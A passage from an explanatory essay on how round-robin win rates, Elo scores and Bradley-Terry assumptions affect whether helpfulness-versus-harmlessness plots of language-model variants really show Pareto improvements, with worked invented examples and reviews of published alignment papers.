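The correction improves predictions only slightly. The predicted odds between related models had been about 9% too close to even on the log-odds scale, and the correction roughly halved that error. But most of its overall gain came from predicting ties better. When the team froze the correction and applied it to newer models, they could not establish that it predicted winners any better. Statistical models that allow cycles helped even less, reducing the average prediction error by at most 0.02%. Relatedness therefore seems to matter more than cycles in these data, but neither matters much for predicting a typical vote.

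Another approach is to estimate the correlations from the votes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1.37 million Arena comparisons of 129 models. With ties counted as half wins, adding correlations raised the number of parameters from 129 to 645. The typical error in the predicted number of wins per pair fell from 29.7 to 17.4 on the data used for fitting. On held-out data it fell only from 27.4 to 27.1, and another measure of error got slightly worse, so most of the apparent improvement was probably overfitting.

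A team with ten variants has only 45 win rates, so it is even less likely to learn the correlations from its own results. But it knows which variants share a training recipe, and Bakshi and colleagues got better predictions from a few parameters based on this kind of outside knowledge than from hundreds of parameters learned from votes alone.

### A pool made only of variants

Neither Arena study tested a pool made only of alignment variants, so applying their results to one requires inference. Bradley-Terry would not work less well just because all the models in such a pool are related. If every pair had the same multiplier, the fit would scale all the scores by that amount.

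Round-robin win rates can mislead when some pairs of variants are more closely related than others. Two checkpoints from one training run are nearly identical, while variants trained with different methods may have much less in common. If comparisons between closely related variants produce more decisive verdicts, a variant's win rate rises when the pool includes close relations that are weaker than it and falls when they are stronger.

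In an invented example, B and C come from one recipe and A from another. Based on strength alone, A would beat B in 51.2% of comparisons and C in 62.2%, and B would beat C in 61.1%. If comparisons within a recipe have a multiplier of 1.19, B beats C in 63.1% of comparisons, more often than A beats C, even though A is stronger than B. With one checkpoint of C in the pool, A still has a higher round-robin win rate than B, 56.7% to 55.9%. With five near-identical checkpoints of C, B leads by 60.7% to 60.4%.

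This reversal is possible only because A and B are almost level. The earlier example, in which A beat B 55% of the time but B did far better against C, departs much more from Bradley-Terry. Relatedness alone could explain it only if the comparison between B and C had a multiplier of about 5. Multipliers of the size found on Arena can determine the order of nearly equal variants, but a larger reversal needs another cause, such as variants that are good at different kinds of prompts.

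Small gaps also make the effect hard to detect. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 52% into 52.7%, a change far too small to see in a few hundred comparisons. If variants tie as often as versions did on Arena, 200 prompts would yield only about 112 decisive verdicts per pair. Tie rates could also differ between pairs, and counting ties as half wins would then pull some win rates closer to 50% than others. Readers can check for this if a team reports wins, ties and losses separately.

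The most practical result concerns a developer deciding whether a new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this decision for 66 pairs of related models. They spent a given number of decisive votes either on direct comparisons or on comparisons between the new version and unrelated models, from which they inferred the win rate with Bradley-Terry:

| Decisive votes | Typical error, direct comparison | Typical error, inferred from unrelated opponents |
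|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 300 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |

More votes keep improving the direct estimate, but the inferred estimate stays about 2.5 points off because Bradley-Terry makes the versions look too evenly matched. The simulation ignores ties and assumes the fitted multipliers are correct, so it illustrates how much error the effect would cause but adds no evidence that the effect exists. In a pool of variants, the bias could be smaller because the other opponents are also related to the new version.

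## When does a point up and to the right show a Pareto improvement?

A point up and to the right shows a Pareto improvement if, on each criterion, every model has a single strength score and a bigger lead in strength always means a higher win rate. If the win rates break that pattern, the plot shows only that the new variant has higher average win rates against the pool.

Suppose a team plots an old variant, O, and a new one, N, and N's point lies above and to the right of O's. By calling N a Pareto improvement, the team could mean any of three things:

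| Claim | What it means | Can adding a third model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool-average dominance | N has a higher round-robin win rate than O on every criterion | Yes |
| Direct dominance | The judge prefers N's answers to O's in more than half of comparisons on every criterion | No |
| Absolute improvement | N does better on a fixed measure for every criterion, such as the share of its answers that are harmful | No |

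A plot of round-robin win rates shows pool-average dominance. In general, none of pool-average dominance, direct dominance and absolute improvement implies another, though readers often take the plot as evidence of the last two.

### When pool averages and direct results agree

Shan and colleagues prove that round-robin win rates rank models by strength when Bradley-Terry holds. This result applies to each axis of a tradeoff plot.

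If N is stronger than O on one criterion, say helpfulness, N also has the higher average win rate on that criterion. To prove this, we can add an imaginary match between each model and itself, counted as a tie, so that N and O face the same opponents. Against each opponent k, N's lead in strength, s_N − s_k, is larger than O's, s_O − s_k, so N has the higher chance of winning and therefore the higher average. The imaginary match adds half a win to every model's total, so removing it leaves the order unchanged. If N and O are equally strong, the same argument gives them equal averages.

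The same argument applies to each criterion, so N is ahead of O on every axis exactly when N is stronger on every criterion. The plot therefore has the correct Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model dominates. Under Bradley-Terry, the stronger model also wins more than half of the direct comparisons, so one model dominates another on pool-average win rates exactly when it dominates in direct comparisons. Adding models to the pool moves the points but never changes which of two points is further up or further right.

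As Shan and colleagues note, the proof needs only a win probability that rises with the difference in strength, not the exact Bradley-Terry formula. The family effects that Bakshi and colleagues measured violate even this weaker condition.

The condition applies to each criterion separately, so a judge's overall preferences can be more complicated. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented example with self-driving cars. Policy A is comfortable, policy B is fast, and 60% of people prefer A overall. A third policy, which picks A or B at random, is acceptably comfortable and fast, and most people prefer it overall to either A or B. If people judged the random policy by averaging their preferences for A and B, it could not beat both. Averaging works for comfort and speed separately but fails for the overall verdict, which is a good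 reason to collect a verdict on each criterion.

Shan and colleagues also applied their method to votes from Arena. Their largest dataset has 35 models, 73,135 decisive votes and five categories of prompts: general, coding, math, creative writing and instruction following. Three models are on the frontier: Gemini 2.5 Pro, a preview of Grok 3, and the March 2025 release of ChatGPT-4o. With only the general, coding and math categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model on the frontier.

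Their sampling method found the reference frontier in every trial, but they computed that frontier from round-robin averages of the same votes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can efficiently recover the frontier those averages give. It doesn't test whether the votes follow Bradley-Terry, or whether the models on the frontier beat the others head to head.

The available votes also determined which models were compared. Shan and colleagues started with 52 models and kept the largest group in which every pair had at least one decisive vote in every category. Different votes could have left a different group, with different averages.

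The frontier also depends on how the analysis treats votes without a winner. Counting them as half a win for each side added MiniMax-M1 to the frontier. Fitting a statistical model of ties instead added MiniMax-M1 and removed ChatGPT-4o. Neither change affected the frontier in two smaller datasets, one on web search and one on questions about images.

These axes are categories of prompts, and voters gave one overall verdict on each pair of answers. A plot of helpfulness against harmlessness usually uses two verdicts on the same pair, one for each criterion, so the Arena results are weak evidence of how well Bradley-Terry fits those verdicts.

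### A false improvement and a hidden one

When Bradley-Terry fails on even one criterion, the plot can show an improvement that the direct comparison contradicts. In this invented example, the helpfulness win rates are those of A, B and C in the earlier worked reversal, with O in A's place and N in B's:

| Criterion | O against N | O against C | N against C | O's average | N's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
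| Helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| Harmlessness | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.550 | 0.625 |

N's point is at (0.600, 0.625) and O's is at (0.575, 0.550), so N is up and to the right. But the judge prefers O's answers on helpfulness in 55% of direct comparisons. If the team replaces O with N, it trades some helpfulness for harmlessness.

For harmlessness, Bradley-Terry predicts from the other two win rates that N beats C about 69% of the time, and the actual rate is 70%. The false improvement comes entirely from helpfulness, where N does much better against C than expected from its results against O.

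Now add D from the same reversal. On helpfulness, O beats D 90% of the time and N beats D 60%. On harmlessness, O beats D 65% of the time and N beats D 70%. O moves to (0.683, 0.583) and N to (0.600, 0.650), so the plot shows a tradeoff. This agrees with the direct comparison, but only because the team happened to include D.

The error can also go the other way. Swap the roles of O and N on helpfulness, so that N beats O 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while O beats C 75%. Leave harmlessness as it was. N now beats O directly on both criteria, but the plot shows a tradeoff, and the team might discard a variant that was better in both respects. Adding D, with its helpfulness results swapped too, makes the improvement visible:

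| Direct result | Pool | O's point | N's point | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeoff | O, N, C | (0.575, 0.550) | (0.600, 0.625) | Improvement |
| Tradeoff | O, N, C, D | (0.683, 0.583) | (0.600, 0.650) | Tradeoff |
| Improvement | O, N, C | (0.600, 0.550) | (0.575, 0.625) | Tradeoff |
| Improvement | O, N, C, D | (0.600, 0.583) | (0.683, 0.650) | Improvement |

Helpfulness is the first coordinate of each point. The plots in the first and last rows both show an improvement, but only the one in the last row matches the direct comparison.

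By the formula for the gap between two scores, N could lead O on the plot by almost 50 percentage points in a pool of three, or almost 89 in a pool of ten, and still lose to O head to head. But N would have to win every comparison with the rest of the pool and O would have to lose every one, which is completely unrealistic for two nearly equal variants.

A more realistic misfit is the four-point gap between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o in their results against Claude 3 Opus. If two variants tie head to head and one does four points better against every other model in a pool of ten, it leads by about 3.6 points on the plot. Misfits of this size can create or hide a lead of a few points, but they can't explain a lead of 20. A claim about two criteria is easier to get wrong than a claim about one, since a mistake on either axis is enough to make it false.

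Leaderboards for AI agents have a similar problem. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that close ranks often don't support a claim that one system beats another, once the analysis specifies the quantity of interest, uses tasks that both systems attempted and allows for uncertainty.

### A higher win rate can come with more harmful answers

Direct dominance avoids the problem of third models but is still a relative measure. Suppose a judge compares O and N for harmlessness on 100 prompts. On 70 of them, both answers are harmless and the judge prefers N's because it includes a safety warning. On 20, the judge sees no difference. On the other 10, O refuses and N gives dangerous instructions.

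N wins 70 comparisons with O, ties 20 and loses 10, for a win rate of 80% if ties count as half a win. But 10% of N's answers are harmful, while none of O's are. If C answers exactly as O does, N also leads on the plot, with an average of 0.80 to O's 0.35. If N were also more helpful by every measure, the plot would show a clear improvement on both axes even though N had become dangerous.

The reverse is also possible. A new variant that eliminates all the harmful answers could win only 20% of harmlessness comparisons, because on the other prompts the judge prefers the old variant's answers, which include warnings.

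The size of the error depends on how the judge handles pairs in which both answers are harmless. If it calls all 70 of these pairs ties, N's win rate falls to 45%, which correctly puts O ahead. If it picks at random, its verdicts on them roughly cancel out. The danger is a judge that consistently prefers some harmless feature, such as a warning, because that preference then outweighs a small number of serious failures.

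Some datasets include both comparisons between answers and ratings of individual answers. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses one called PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 90,000 prompts with two answers each. Its labels identify the more helpful answer and the safer one, and rate the severity of each answer's safety violation from 0 to 3. With labels like these, a team can report N's win rate on harmlessness alongside the share of N's answers rated 2 or 3 for severity.

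For its hardest test, *Conformal Arbitrage* kept only prompts where the two answers differed in severity and the more helpful one was less safe. That left 3,552 prompts, about 4% of the total. A tradeoff plot is supposed to reveal these conflicts, but the other 96% of prompts would largely determine a win rate calculated over all of them.

A single judge's scores can conflict with its pairwise choices. Wang and colleagues count a judge as inconsistent if it prefers the answer with the lower score, calls a tie between answers with different scores, or picks a winner between answers with equal scores. The last case isn't necessarily a mistake, because a scale from 1 to 5 is coarse and one of two answers rated 4 may still be slightly better. But it means a team can't infer a difference in scores from a win rate.

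Arena voters can choose "both bad", which gives a limited absolute judgment of the two answers. Voters chose it in 11.5% of the records in the dataset of 35 models that Shan and colleagues used, and in 21% of those in their dataset of questions about images. Their main analysis drops these votes, and their alternative analyses treat them as ties. Either way, the axes don't show how often voters thought neither answer was any good.

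All the variants can get worse while the plot stays the same, for example if every answer becomes one level more severe and the judge still ranks them in the same order. A team that compares only its latest variants with one another would not notice the decline.

Axes based on separate scores avoid this problem. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which introduces a training method called RACO, plots its helpfulness and harmlessness frontiers using scores from two fixed judge models, so adding another method doesn't move the existing points. The paper separately reports win rates against named baselines, with GPT-5.1 judging both criteria but giving priority to harmlessness. Some of RACO's leads were smaller in the settings that put more weight on harmlessness. The separate scores can still have the weaknesses of separate grading described earlier.

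### Distances, curves and areas

Even when Bradley-Terry holds and the order on each axis is right, the distances between points depend on which opponents are in the pool. Suppose N's strength is 1 higher than O's, so N wins about 73% of their direct comparisons. Against an opponent halfway between them, N wins 62.2% of the time and O wins 37.8%, a difference of about 24 percentage points. Against an opponent 4 below O, N wins 99.3% and O wins 98.2%, a difference of about 1.1 percentage points. The same gap in strength produces a win-rate difference about 22 times larger against the first opponent.

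Shan and colleagues give a limit on this shrinkage. If no two models in the pool differ by more than 2 in strength, a gap of 1 between two of them appears as at least 0.105 on the axis. If the largest difference is 4, that minimum falls to 0.018. Adding a few very weak models, such as untrained baselines, can therefore make the good variants look almost identical.

Adding a strong model moves every other point down and to the left. If a new variant beats O, N and C 90% of the time on both criteria, O falls from (0.575, 0.550) to (0.417, 0.400) and N falls from (0.600, 0.625) to (0.433, 0.450), even though their answers haven't changed. Someone comparing the new plot with the old one might conclude that both variants had become less helpful and more harmful.

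For the same reason, points from different papers don't belong on one plot. The problem also affects win rates against a fixed baseline. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) warns that its win rates, which depend on the reference answers it used, are not comparable with those on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard or in other papers. To compare a small model with larger ones, the study ran them all through the same evaluation.

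The pool also affects the apparent exchange rate between criteria. Suppose variants P, Q and R have helpfulness strengths of 0, 1 and 2 and harmlessness strengths of 2, 1 and 0, so each step gains one unit of helpfulness and loses one unit of harmlessness. The table shows their points in three pools. The first contains only these three variants. The second adds ten early checkpoints with a helpfulness strength of −3, and the third instead adds ten very helpful models with a strength of 5. All the added models are as harmless as Q:

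| Pool | P | Q | R | Harmlessness lost per point of helpfulness, P to Q | Same, Q to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R only | (0.194, 0.806) | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.806, 0.194) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With ten unhelpful checkpoints | (0.826, 0.744) | (0.902, 0.500) | (0.962, 0.256) | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| With ten very helpful models | (0.038, 0.744) | (0.098, 0.500) | (0.174, 0.256) | 4.0 | 3.2 |

When the pool contains only the three variants, each point gained in helpfulness comes with a one-point loss in harmlessness. Adding the unhelpful checkpoints raises that loss to three or four points, because all three variants already beat those checkpoints on helpfulness nearly every time and have little room to gain. A team that read the second plot literally might decide that further gains in helpfulness would reduce harmlessness too much.

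The shape of the frontier changes too. The three points lie on a straight line in the first pool, but the frontier bulges outward at Q in the second and bends inward in the third. This matters because developers sometimes judge a method by whether it beats the straight line between two existing models. They could reach any point on that line by sending each prompt to one of the two models at random. *Conformal Arbitrage* reports that its method beat such random mixes on average at every setting.

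On a plot of round-robin win rates, whether one model looks better than another can depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose a team sends each prompt to P or R with equal probability. This mix ties with Q head to head on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it matches Q on harmlessness against all the added models. On helpfulness, Q beats the unhelpful checkpoints 98.2% of the time, and the mix beats them 97.3% of the time. Against the very helpful models, Q wins 1.8% of the time and the mix wins 2.7%. Q therefore looks better than the mix when the unhelpful checkpoints are added to the pool, and worse when the very helpful models are added. P, Q and R all fit Bradley-Terry exactly, but the mix doesn't, because it sends some prompts to a weak model and others to a strong one.

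Researchers often summarize a frontier by the area it encloses, called the hypervolume because the idea extends to more than two criteria. They choose a reference point at the lower left, draw a rectangle from it to each point on the frontier, and measure the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. Tu, Gandy and colleagues (2022) warn in *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* that this measure can mislead because it is sensitive to the scale of the axes. Stretching or squeezing an axis without changing the order of the points keeps the same models on the frontier but changes the area. With the reference point at (0, 0), Q's rectangle has an area of 0.25 in the pool of three and 0.45 after the team adds the ten unhelpful checkpoints.

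The choice of reference point can change which method wins. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule that places the point below the worst value on each axis by a tenth of the range. Suppose one training method produces Q and another produces P and R, all in the same pool. With the reference point at (0, 0), P and R together cover an area of 0.275 and Q covers 0.250, so the second method wins. Under the rule, the reference point is about (0.133, 0.133). Q then covers 0.135 and P and R together cover 0.079, so the first method wins. None of the three variants dominates another, so neither result shows a Pareto improvement.

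### Cycles of direct dominance

Direct dominance can form a cycle, which dominance in average win rates cannot. In the earlier cycle, X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X, each two thirds of the time. If the judge's verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness both follow that pattern, each variant directly dominates the one it beats, and all three points lie at (0.5, 0.5) on the plot. If the team discards every variant that another directly dominates, it will have none left.

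Round-robin averages are ordinary numbers, so they can't form a cycle. At least one variant in the pool therefore has no other variant above and to the right of it, regardless of how the comparisons turn out.

A cycle of direct dominance requires a cycle in the same direction on every criterion, so it should be rarer than a cycle on one criterion. Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models when their judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. A cycle of direct dominance is unlikely for most teams, but Xu and colleagues tested models from many developers, and a pool of similar variants could behave differently.

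*Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* proposes a rule for such cases. The rule rejects an option only if another option dominates it and no chain of dominance leads back from the rejected option to the other. It keeps X, Y and Z because the cycle provides a chain from each to the others. It would reject a fourth variant that all three dominated and that dominated none of them.

A more common problem arises when a team treats small losses as ties. Suppose each of ten successive versions is more helpful than the one before but wins only 49% of harmlessness comparisons against it. The team counts 49% as a tie and calls each version a Pareto improvement. If Bradley-Terry holds, the tenth version wins only about 40% of harmlessness comparisons with the original, so the ten changes together clearly trade harmlessness for helpfulness.

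Often no variant beats all the others on every criterion, even when the win rates contain no cycle, because one is the most helpful and another the most harmless. Bhatia and colleagues point out that randomly mixing the options doesn't always solve this. They suggest deciding in advance which combinations of win rates are acceptable, such as at least 40% on both criteria, or at least 30% on each and 90% in total. They then look for the mix whose worst result against any opponent comes closest to meeting that requirement. In their study of self-driving policies, these mixes did better in people's overall preferences than the mix chosen from overall verdicts alone.

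In the false improvement above, N won 45% of comparisons with O on helpfulness and 55% on harmlessness, so it meets both of these requirements. O also meets them against N, with 55% on helpfulness and 45% on harmlessness. A team that cared more about harmlessness could reasonably release N, but it would be accepting a tradeoff.

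## What do published helpfulness and harmlessness plots rest on?

The best-known plots use Elo scores fitted to crowdworkers' choices. Several newer ones use grades from fixed scoring models, which don't depend on which other models are compared. The largest improvements in these plots are too big to be explained by the effect of including a third model. A more common problem is that the judge's instructions often reward helpfulness on the harmlessness axis.

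### A round robin of four methods

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports round-robin win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness from a human evaluation. The team first trains helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful versions of a model. Subtracting the unhelpful model's weights from the helpful model's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and subtracting the harmful model's weights from the harmless model's gives one for harmlessness. The team then adds both vectors to the original model.

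They compared the result with three other methods. Reward Soup averages the weights of models trained separately for each criterion. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning to maximize helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. BFPO trains on pairs of answers, using a single ranking that combines the two criteria.

The evaluation had 50 questions for each criterion, and more than three people ranked the four answers to each question. The team turned these rankings into round-robin win rates:

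| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 0.775 | 0.522 |
| BFPO | 0.523 | 0.341 |
| Reward Soup | 0.384 | 0.586 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.318 | 0.550 |

On a tradeoff plot, preference vectors would be above and to the right of BFPO, by 25 percentage points on helpfulness and 18 on harmlessness. These average win rates don't show how often people preferred one method to the other head to head, but they limit how misleading the plot could be. BFPO could win the direct comparison on helpfulness only if preference vectors did more than 38 points better than BFPO, on average, against the other two methods. On harmlessness, that gap would have to exceed 27 points. A Bradley-Terry fit to the averages predicts that preference vectors beat BFPO about 70% of the time on helpfulness and 64% on harmlessness.

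Leaving one rival out is also unlikely to reverse the order. A reversal would require preference vectors to do at least 76 points better than BFPO against the missing rival on helpfulness, and at least 54 points better on harmlessness.

Reward Soup also scores higher than Safe-RLHF on both measures, but only by 6.6 points on helpfulness and 3.6 on harmlessness. Removing preference vectors from the pool would reverse their order on harmlessness if Reward Soup's win rate against preference vectors was as little as 11 points higher than Safe-RLHF's. Chance could also explain the gap between them, because with 50 questions the difference between two methods has a standard error of roughly 4 to 9 points, depending on how much the people ranking the same question agree. Because each person ranked all four answers, anyone with the original rankings could delete one method and recompute the scores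 exactly.

Other measures support the improvement over BFPO. The team trained three base models with each method and graded the answers with GPT-4o and with separate reward models. Preference vectors scored higher than BFPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness every time. However, the team compared refusal rates on only one base model, where the preference-vector version refused 10.1% of harmless questions and the BFPO version refused 6.5%.

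Liang, Agrawal and colleagues claim only that their method, preference vectors, is the most helpful and has competitive harmlessness. The helpfulness claim is well supported, but "competitive" is a little generous, because GPT-4o graded Reward Soup as more harmless on all three base models, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Choosing preference vectors over Reward Soup therefore means giving up some harmlessness for more helpfulness.

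### Anthropic's Elo plots

Anthropic's 2022 plots use larger pools and show Elo scores instead of averages. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compares models of several sizes, some trained on helpfulness comparisons only and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their answers at each turn.

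Bai, Jones and colleagues fitted Elo scores to the resulting win rates and also showed the scores as win rates against one 52-billion-parameter reference model. They describe win rates and Elo scores as conceptually interchangeable, which is true only to the extent that the Bradley-Terry model fits the data.

They found that models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers, while models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were very helpful and much less harmful. They did not claim to have removed the conflict between the two criteria. Because the claimed difference is large, the claim doesn't depend on the exact scores.

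The scores were less stable. Some models' Elo scores were closer together than those of similar models were in an earlier Anthropic paper. The team attributed this mainly to a change in how the models sampled words. They also suspected that the workers had changed, or had come to expect more after using better models.

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) used the same procedure to test models that had learned harmlessness from another model's judgments instead of people's. It covered 24 checkpoints, with 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The main plot omits error bars for readability, but another plot in the paper includes them.

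Twenty-four models form 276 pairs, so an even schedule would give about 37 helpfulness comparisons and 29 harmlessness comparisons per pair. A win rate based on so few comparisons has a standard error of eight or nine percentage points. The Elo scores are more precise because the fit also uses each model's results against all the others. For two evenly matched models, the difference between their Elo scores would have a standard error of about 16 points on helpfulness and 18 on harmlessness.

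That extra precision depends on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. The calculation also treats the comparisons as independent, although workers made several in each conversation. A gap of 20 or 30 points between two checkpoints on this plot would therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

The paper claims that models trained on AI feedback "learn to be less harmful at a given level of helpfulness", and it describes the plot as a rough outline of each method's Pareto frontier. Anthropic later made a stronger claim. The plot's caption in *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic policy memo from April 2023, describes a Pareto improvement, with the new method "both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Claude's Constitution*, an Anthropic post about its chatbot, says that the training "can produce" such an improvement.

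These claims differ because a model can be less harmful than others at the same level of helpfulness without being more helpful than all of them. It is also unclear whether "standard RLHF" means the models trained only for helpfulness or those trained for both criteria. The paper says that the new models did very well on harmlessness "without a great cost to their helpfulness", which is a weaker claim than saying they improved on both.

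The plot supports the paper's claim, as long as harmlessness means what the workers understood it to mean. Elo scores can't show whether any one new model beat a particular older model head to head on both criteria.

### What judges count as harmless

Anthropic changed its instructions for judging harmlessness between the two 2022 papers. Workers had been asked to choose the more harmless answer, and the second paper's instructions added that they should prefer the less evasive one if both were equally harmless. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues made this change because their earlier models often gave canned refusals such as "I can't answer that", and they wanted models to explain their objections instead.

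An invented example shows how much the judge's criterion can matter. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harm, variant E always gives a canned refusal. Variant F explains its refusal on 90 prompts and gives a harmful answer on the other 10. A judge who considers only harm calls 90 ties and picks E 10 times, so F's win rate is 45% if a tie counts as half a win. A judge who prefers the less evasive of two harmless answers picks F 90 times, so its win rate is 90%. For the same set of answers, F is 35 Elo points behind E with the first judge and about 380 points ahead with the second.

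Something similar seems to have happened to the models trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their harmlessness Elo fell late in training, yet they kept improving on a separate measure of harm that doesn't compare models with each other. This measure used another language model to predict how people would rate the harmfulness of a conversation from 0 to 4. The team averaged the predicted ratings of 256 answers to each of 64 prompts. They suspect that the Elo scores fell because the models were becoming more evasive, but warn that the 0-to-4 ratings may be poorly calibrated.

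This matters for the claimed Pareto improvement because the older models had learned from comparisons that probably rewarded evasiveness, and the team then tested them by a different standard. If developers want a model that explains its refusals, the new standard is the right one and the improvement is real. But the plot then shows a gain in a mixture of safety and helpfulness, and doesn't by itself show that the new models gave fewer harmful answers.

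The new instructions probably also explain why the harmlessness scores of the two kinds of older model were much closer in the second paper than in the first. Penalizing evasiveness raises the scores of the models trained only for helpfulness and lowers those of the others. But Anthropic had also hired its workers through a different company and improved its base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

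Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) provide a clearer case in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They tested whether a model could learn to be harmless from little more than the principle "do what's best for humanity". They trained three 175-billion-parameter models from the same starting point. One learned from the principle alone, one from the principle plus human comparisons of helpfulness, and one from the usual longer list of principles plus the same comparisons.

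Crowdworkers compared the models and were again told to punish evasiveness when both answers were harmless. The model that learned only from the general principle became steadily less helpful, and its harmlessness Elo also suffered. But it appeared to be the most harmless of the three on the 0-to-4 measure of harm. Kundu and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different notions of harm and need not agree.

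The two measures also rank the other models differently. By Elo score, the model trained on the general principle and helpfulness data was nearly as harmless as the one trained on the longer list, but on the separate measure it was more harmless. Which of the two is more harmless therefore depends on whether evasiveness counts as harm. By both measures, the model trained on the principle and helpfulness data became more harmless during training, and its helpfulness Elo also rose, so its improvement over the starting model is well supported.

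Rewarding helpfulness on both axes can also hide a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A variant that gives fuller, friendlier answers gains on the helpfulness axis, and also on the harmlessness axis whenever both answers are safe. This makes the two scores more likely to rise together on the plot.

### The same models judged by GPT-4 and by people

Safe-RLHF, one of the rivals to preference vectors, comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. They put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of training, which produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. They then compared all four models in pairs and fitted Elo scores, once with GPT-4 as the judge and once with people. Here is how much Beaver-v3 gained over Alpaca-7B, with the win rate that each gain implies:

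| Criterion | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 245 points (80%) | 364 points (89%) |
| Harmlessness | 268 points (82%) | 238 points (80%) |

Dai and colleagues call GPT-4's and people's verdicts almost consistent. Both show gains in helpfulness and harmlessness, but GPT-4's scores show a slightly larger gain in harmlessness, while people's scores show a much larger gain in helpfulness. The two plots therefore give different estimates of how much the training improved each.

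GPT-4's instructions for judging harmlessness listed 14 kinds of harm. They added that once an answer avoids these, "it has to try to bring more helpful information". So the harmlessness axis, much like Anthropic's, also rewards helpfulness when both answers are safe.

The claim that Beaver-v3 improved on Alpaca-7B is still one of the best supported. Both judges' results imply win rates of about 80% or more on both criteria, and a misfit of a few points couldn't reverse that. People also labeled each answer as safe or unsafe, and the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is direct evidence of less harm, and it doesn't depend on which other models were in the comparison pool. The helpfulness result is less general, because many of the test prompts were about dangerous topics or came from attempts to break the models.

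According to Dai and colleagues, the third round mostly maintained harmlessness instead of increasing it, because the model was already fairly safe. The large total gain therefore doesn't show that each round was a Pareto improvement.

### Fixed opponents and fixed scores

Dai and colleagues also asked whether their method beats a simpler one, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness score during training. They tried seven multiples, from 0.01 to 100, and plotted each model's win rates against Alpaca-7B, as judged by GPT-4.

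They conclude that very high and very low multiples sacrifice one criterion for the other, and that even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, improve the model less than Safe-RLHF does. The plot supports this conclusion for gains over Alpaca-7B, but it doesn't show whether Safe-RLHF would beat the moderate versions head to head.

Other plots don't use opponents. *PEO* (Liu, 2025) trains one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, mixes their weights, then moves the mixed weights further in the directions that training had moved the two models. The axes of its main plot are average scores from the Safe RLHF project's reward model for helpfulness and cost model for harm. RACO, the method for conflicting objectives mentioned earlier, also plots scores from fixed models. It reports win rates separately, but they can't show a Pareto improvement because the judge gives a single verdict that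 puts harmlessness first.

Liu claims that PEO gives a better Pareto frontier than the alternatives, and tests it on four base models and five sets of prompts. PEO has the best helpfulness score in all 20 combinations and the best harm score in 16. In the other four, it trades some harmlessness for helpfulness. A lower harm score is better:

| Base model and prompts | PEO: helpfulness, harm | Rival with the best harm score: helpfulness, harm |
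|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, Vicuna prompts | 15.35, −15.30 | Trained for harmlessness: 5.88, −15.84 |
| Llama 1 7B, Anthropic prompts | 13.59, −12.67 | Safe-RLHF, third round: 2.12, −15.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, Vicuna prompts | 12.78, −14.95 | Trained for helpfulness: 5.99, −15.60 |
| Mistral 7B, Vicuna prompts | 10.72, −14.19 | Trained for helpfulness: 7.17, −15.20 |

In the last two rows, the rival with the best harm score was trained only for helpfulness. This suggests that small differences in harm score are weak evidence about safety on the Vicuna prompts.

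The claim is therefore mostly supported on its own scale, but that scale has a weakness that win rates from independent judges wouldn't share. Liu chose how to mix and extend the weights by trying many settings on a separate set of prompts and comparing the same two scores, so some of the gain may come from settings that these scoring models happen to rate highly. On one set of prompts, for example, PEO raised the helpfulness score of Llama 1 7B to 12.81, while the best rival reached 5.24. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at high values.

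The scoring models also make many mistakes on ordinary pairs. Dai and colleagues report that the final versions agreed with people on about 74% of helpfulness comparisons and 70% of harmlessness comparisons. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues used these versions for their grades.

Liu also compares PEO directly with each rival and plots a win rate for each criterion. These are the right comparisons for a claim of direct dominance, but Liu names no separate judge for them, so they probably rely on the same two scoring models. If so, they would repeat any bias in the main plot, and human judgments would be a much stronger test.

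## What evidence would show that one variant is better on both criteria?

The best evidence is a direct comparison of the two variants on each criterion, with enough prompts that neither result is likely to be due to chance. If the judge prefers the new variant, N, to the old one, O, in clearly more than half of comparisons on helpfulness and in clearly more than half on harmlessness, N directly dominates O, however either variant performs against other models.

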